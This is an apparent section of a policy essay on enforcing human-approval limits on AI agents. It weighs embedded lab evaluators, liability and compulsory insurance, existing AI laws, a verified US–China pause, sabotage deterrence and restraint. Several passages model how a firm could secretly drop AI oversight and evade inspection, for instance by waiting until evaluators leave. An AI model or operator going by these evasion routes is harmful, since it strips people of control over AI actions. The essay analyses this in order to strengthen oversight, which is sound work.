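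One term that matters particularly for limits on authority bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that nobody reads the changes they approve. This would be the best evidence of an eroding limit, and the log would show nothing wrong. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark and Apollo could not establish it independently, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not the remark.

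#### Would evaluators catch a hidden defector?

Suppose a firm secretly drops its approval rule, and evaluators with good access have a 10% chance of noticing in any month. They would have a 72% chance of discovering the breach within a year, but only a 34% chance within four months. If the firm gains 2 from the breach, as in the payment example, it must lose at least 2.8 from discovery in the first case and 5.8 in the second to deter the breach. If the firm waits until the evaluators have left, it runs no risk of being caught by them. Permanent evaluators are therefore much better than temporary ones, and Amodei originally proposed permanent ones.

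Evaluators may also have too much to read, and so face the same temptation to delegate to AI as everyone else. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

An evaluator can verify only the limits a company has adopted. Anthropic has not promised that a person will review all the code Claude writes, so METR could find that hardly anyone reviews it and still have no breach to report. Publishing that finding would still be useful, because rivals in an assurance game need to know what the others are doing.

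The companies choose their own evaluators, which is a weakness. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But an evaluator may still fear losing its access if it publishes harsh reports. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

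Inspection depends less on every company taking part than other proposals do. Evaluators hardly slow a company down, so it can admit them without losing much ground to rivals that don't. The main drawback is the risk of leaks, which is why Anthropic withholds model architecture from people who may also work for its competitors.

### Making the delegating firm pay

Liability rules change *s*, the share of the harm that the delegating firm bears. In the earlier example, a firm worth $500 million gained $10 million a year by risking a $10 billion disaster, and it delegated once the yearly chance of disaster fell below 2%. Making the firm legally liable for all $10 billion would not change that threshold, because the firm still could not pay more than it owns.

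Compulsory insurance could close the gap. If the firm had to insure the full $10 billion and the chance of disaster were 1% a year, an insurer would charge at least $100 million a year. That is ten times the gain, so the firm would keep its employee until the chance fell to about 0.1%.

This works only if the insurer knows what the firm is doing. A hidden defector would get a low premium by telling the insurer that an employee approves every payment. If the insurer could refuse to pay after a disaster, the victims would get almost nothing, and the firm would again be risking only $500 million. A better law would make the insurer compensate the victims first and then recover what it can from the firm. The insurer would then have a strong reason to inspect the firm's agents, for example by comparing the bank's payments with the approvals in the log.

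Insurers would also struggle to set the price, because they could learn little about the risk even from a decade without a disaster. No private insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy. The United States requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute after an accident at any plant, but it caps the total they owe.

Governments can also sue under existing law. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such lawsuits raise *s* after the harm has happened, so a company will take that increase into account in advance only if it expects the state to find out and win.

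### What do existing laws require?

The EU AI Act comes closest to limiting AI authority, but its duty of human oversight for high-risk systems does not generally require anyone to approve a system's actions. An agent that acts freely while someone watches and can stop it may therefore comply. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses probably does not cover an agent that pays a firm's suppliers.

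The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 53 as transparency measures. Laws of this kind make developers disclose how they manage serious risks, but they do not seem to require a person to approve anything an AI system does.

Amodei, whose company supported all three, no longer thinks transparency is enough. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, much as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. These powers would mainly limit development and release. The legal "speed limits" in Amodei's November essay come closer to limiting authority, because they concern AI systems that design their own successors.

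A law could also limit authority directly, for instance by requiring a person to approve any payment above $10,000 that an AI agent proposes. A firm that complied would no longer lose customers to domestic rivals that had legally stopped using human approvers. A regulator should also catch more hidden defectors than a party to a private contract would, because it can demand bank records and doesn't have to prove that it suffered a loss before it fines a firm.

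It is much harder to require by law that reviewers pay attention, because people who must rule on every action still approve many that they should refuse. A regulator could insert faulty payments into firms' queues and fine firms whose reviewers miss too many. Unlike the certification of Responsible Care, this test would measure what the law is meant to protect.

Foreign firms that sell in a country must obey its rules there, but those rules do not stop them from delegating more to AI at home. The country's own armed forces are likely to be exempt, as they are in the EU.

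### A verified pause

As Gan describes Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited facilities. Research would be transparent.

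A hidden defector would need an undeclared data centre or a way to misuse a declared one, and the inspections target both. Making the arrangement last long enough is the harder problem. Plan A calls for a 60-month pause, but in Gan's illustrative calculation, even matched and verified safety research supports cooperation only until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost.

Plan A would do little to limit AI authority. For five years, both countries would have models as capable as the best human experts, and each could give those models more and more control over its companies, government offices and weapons without training anything new. An inspector who counted chips would see no violation. The pause might speed up delegation, because companies that could no longer compete by building better models might compete by letting their existing models act without human approval. A plan of this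 kind would need a separate agreement on authority, with much more intrusive inspections.

### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter each other without an agreement. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting its training runs and, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Rival states have a reason to stop such a project because they are in danger whether its owner loses control of the AI or uses it against them.

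Sabotage is attractive mainly because rivals can threaten a state's data centres even if that state has signed nothing. But the threat has to be believable, and an example with invented figures shows why it may not be. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded. Sabotage would certainly stop the project, but it would also carry a 10% chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 500, which is an expected loss of 50. The rival then prefers sabotage only if it thinks the project has more than a 50% chance of success. If sabotage works only 70% of the time and the risk of war is the same, that threshold rises to 71%. A state could therefore work undisturbed for years while its project seemed unlikely to succeed, and by the time its rivals were willing to attack, it might have copied the model elsewhere.

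A rival might also start a war by mistake, if it put a project's chance of success at 80% when the project was making no progress. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend clear warnings about what would provoke each level of response, more openness about data centres, and building the centres far from cities. These measures would reduce misunderstandings and civilian deaths, but leaders would also find it easier to order a strike that killed fewer people.

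Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They also cite several researchers who doubt that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, because that state would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level.

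Sabotage is a poor way to enforce limits on AI authority. An army can let its drones choose their own targets by changing a software setting, without building a data centre, and spies might never learn of the change. Even if they did, destroying a data centre would not restore the requirement for human approval in thousands of drones that already had the software.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest start from the same fear of preventive attack and suggest that the United States could reduce it by reassuring its rivals. They use "restraint" to mean a strategy of not threatening another country's survival, even if powerful AI made that easy. The strategy limits how a state uses its advantage but not how capable its AI becomes.

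Rivals may be easier to reassure than they first appear, because they would be in danger only if several things were true. To use invented figures, suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that it would use it to destroy China's independence. The combined chance is 6%. If reassurance halves the 40% to 20%, the combined chance falls to 3%, which might be low enough for China not to risk a war. If the official were already certain of the first two, the same reassurance would only reduce the danger from 40% to 20%. The example illustrates why Patell and Guest think reassurance has a reasonable chance of working under realistic uncertainty, and much less when American dominance looks certain.

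A country can try to reassure others with a promise, but the promise is credible only if an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. Powerful AI could make today's penalties trivial, since a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from a damaged reputation. A country's intentions can also change, because a new president may have different aims and power may change the aims of the people who hold it. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it.

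The United States could instead make it difficult or impossible for itself to carry out the attack, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". Other measures in their paper include writing respect for national sovereignty into the documents that govern how models behave, and changing who may use powerful systems and how. Some of these could also limit AI authority, for example by preventing a system from acting against another country unless several officials approve.

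The United States could adopt these measures without waiting for China. Hidden defection is a more serious problem, because a government that planned to attack later would have every reason to appear restrained now. Measures that change what a government can do are therefore worth more than statements about what it intends. A rival would still have to verify those measures, which would be difficult because it would involve inspecting software.

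### Who might gain from the limits?

A common objection is that limits let whoever ignores them take the lead. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as the blogger Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Gan gives a more precise version. If a foreign follower keeps racing, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk can lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance worldwide. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are very capable, so the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

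Amodei also wants to slow the follower. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's research or the spread of knowledge lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up. But these restrictions also make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

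The objection is weaker against most limits on authority, because a country that falls behind can drop an approval rule much faster than it can recover a lost lead in model development. Delegated AI research and decisive military strikes are the exceptions.

A company can also appear to hold back without limiting AI authority where it matters most. According to Outlook India, Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could still let its best model run its research unsupervised, and outsiders would know less about that model than if the company had released it.

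#### Established companies

Rules can protect large companies from new competitors. Compliance costs of $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 40% at one that earns $5 million. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore apply their main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. It also reports that startups dispute whether this spares them the burden.

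A revenue threshold makes sense for rules on building the most advanced models, since few small companies can afford to build them, but it works badly for limits on authority. A small payment firm can rent the same model as a large one and give it just as much access to the banking network, and the small firm has less to lose. A firm worth $5 million would bear at most 0.05% of the losses from a $10 billion disaster, so exempting small firms would exempt some of those with the strongest reason to take the risk. A threshold based on what the agent can do, such as the total it can pay out in a day, would match the danger better and still exempt most small firms.

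Assurance contracts raise a similar concern, because a few leading companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high. A standard open to any company, with published terms and an outside auditor, would be harder to misuse.

#### The enforcer

Any agency strong enough to stop a hidden defector can also abuse its power. If it can withdraw a model from use, it could do so because the developer has annoyed the government rather than because the model is dangerous. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. A federal judge found that officials had used a law about sabotage to punish criticism, and a licensing system might have given the same officials a quicker and less visible way to punish it.

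A legislature could reduce the danger by defining narrowly what the agency may act on, requiring it to publish its evidence, and letting companies appeal to a court before a permanent ban. It could also assign inspection and punishment to different people. Today's evaluators have no power to punish, but they depend on the companies for access. If all developers paid a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an independent board used it to assign evaluators, neither the companies nor the government in power could choose a friendly evaluator. The board's members would need fixed terms for the same reason.
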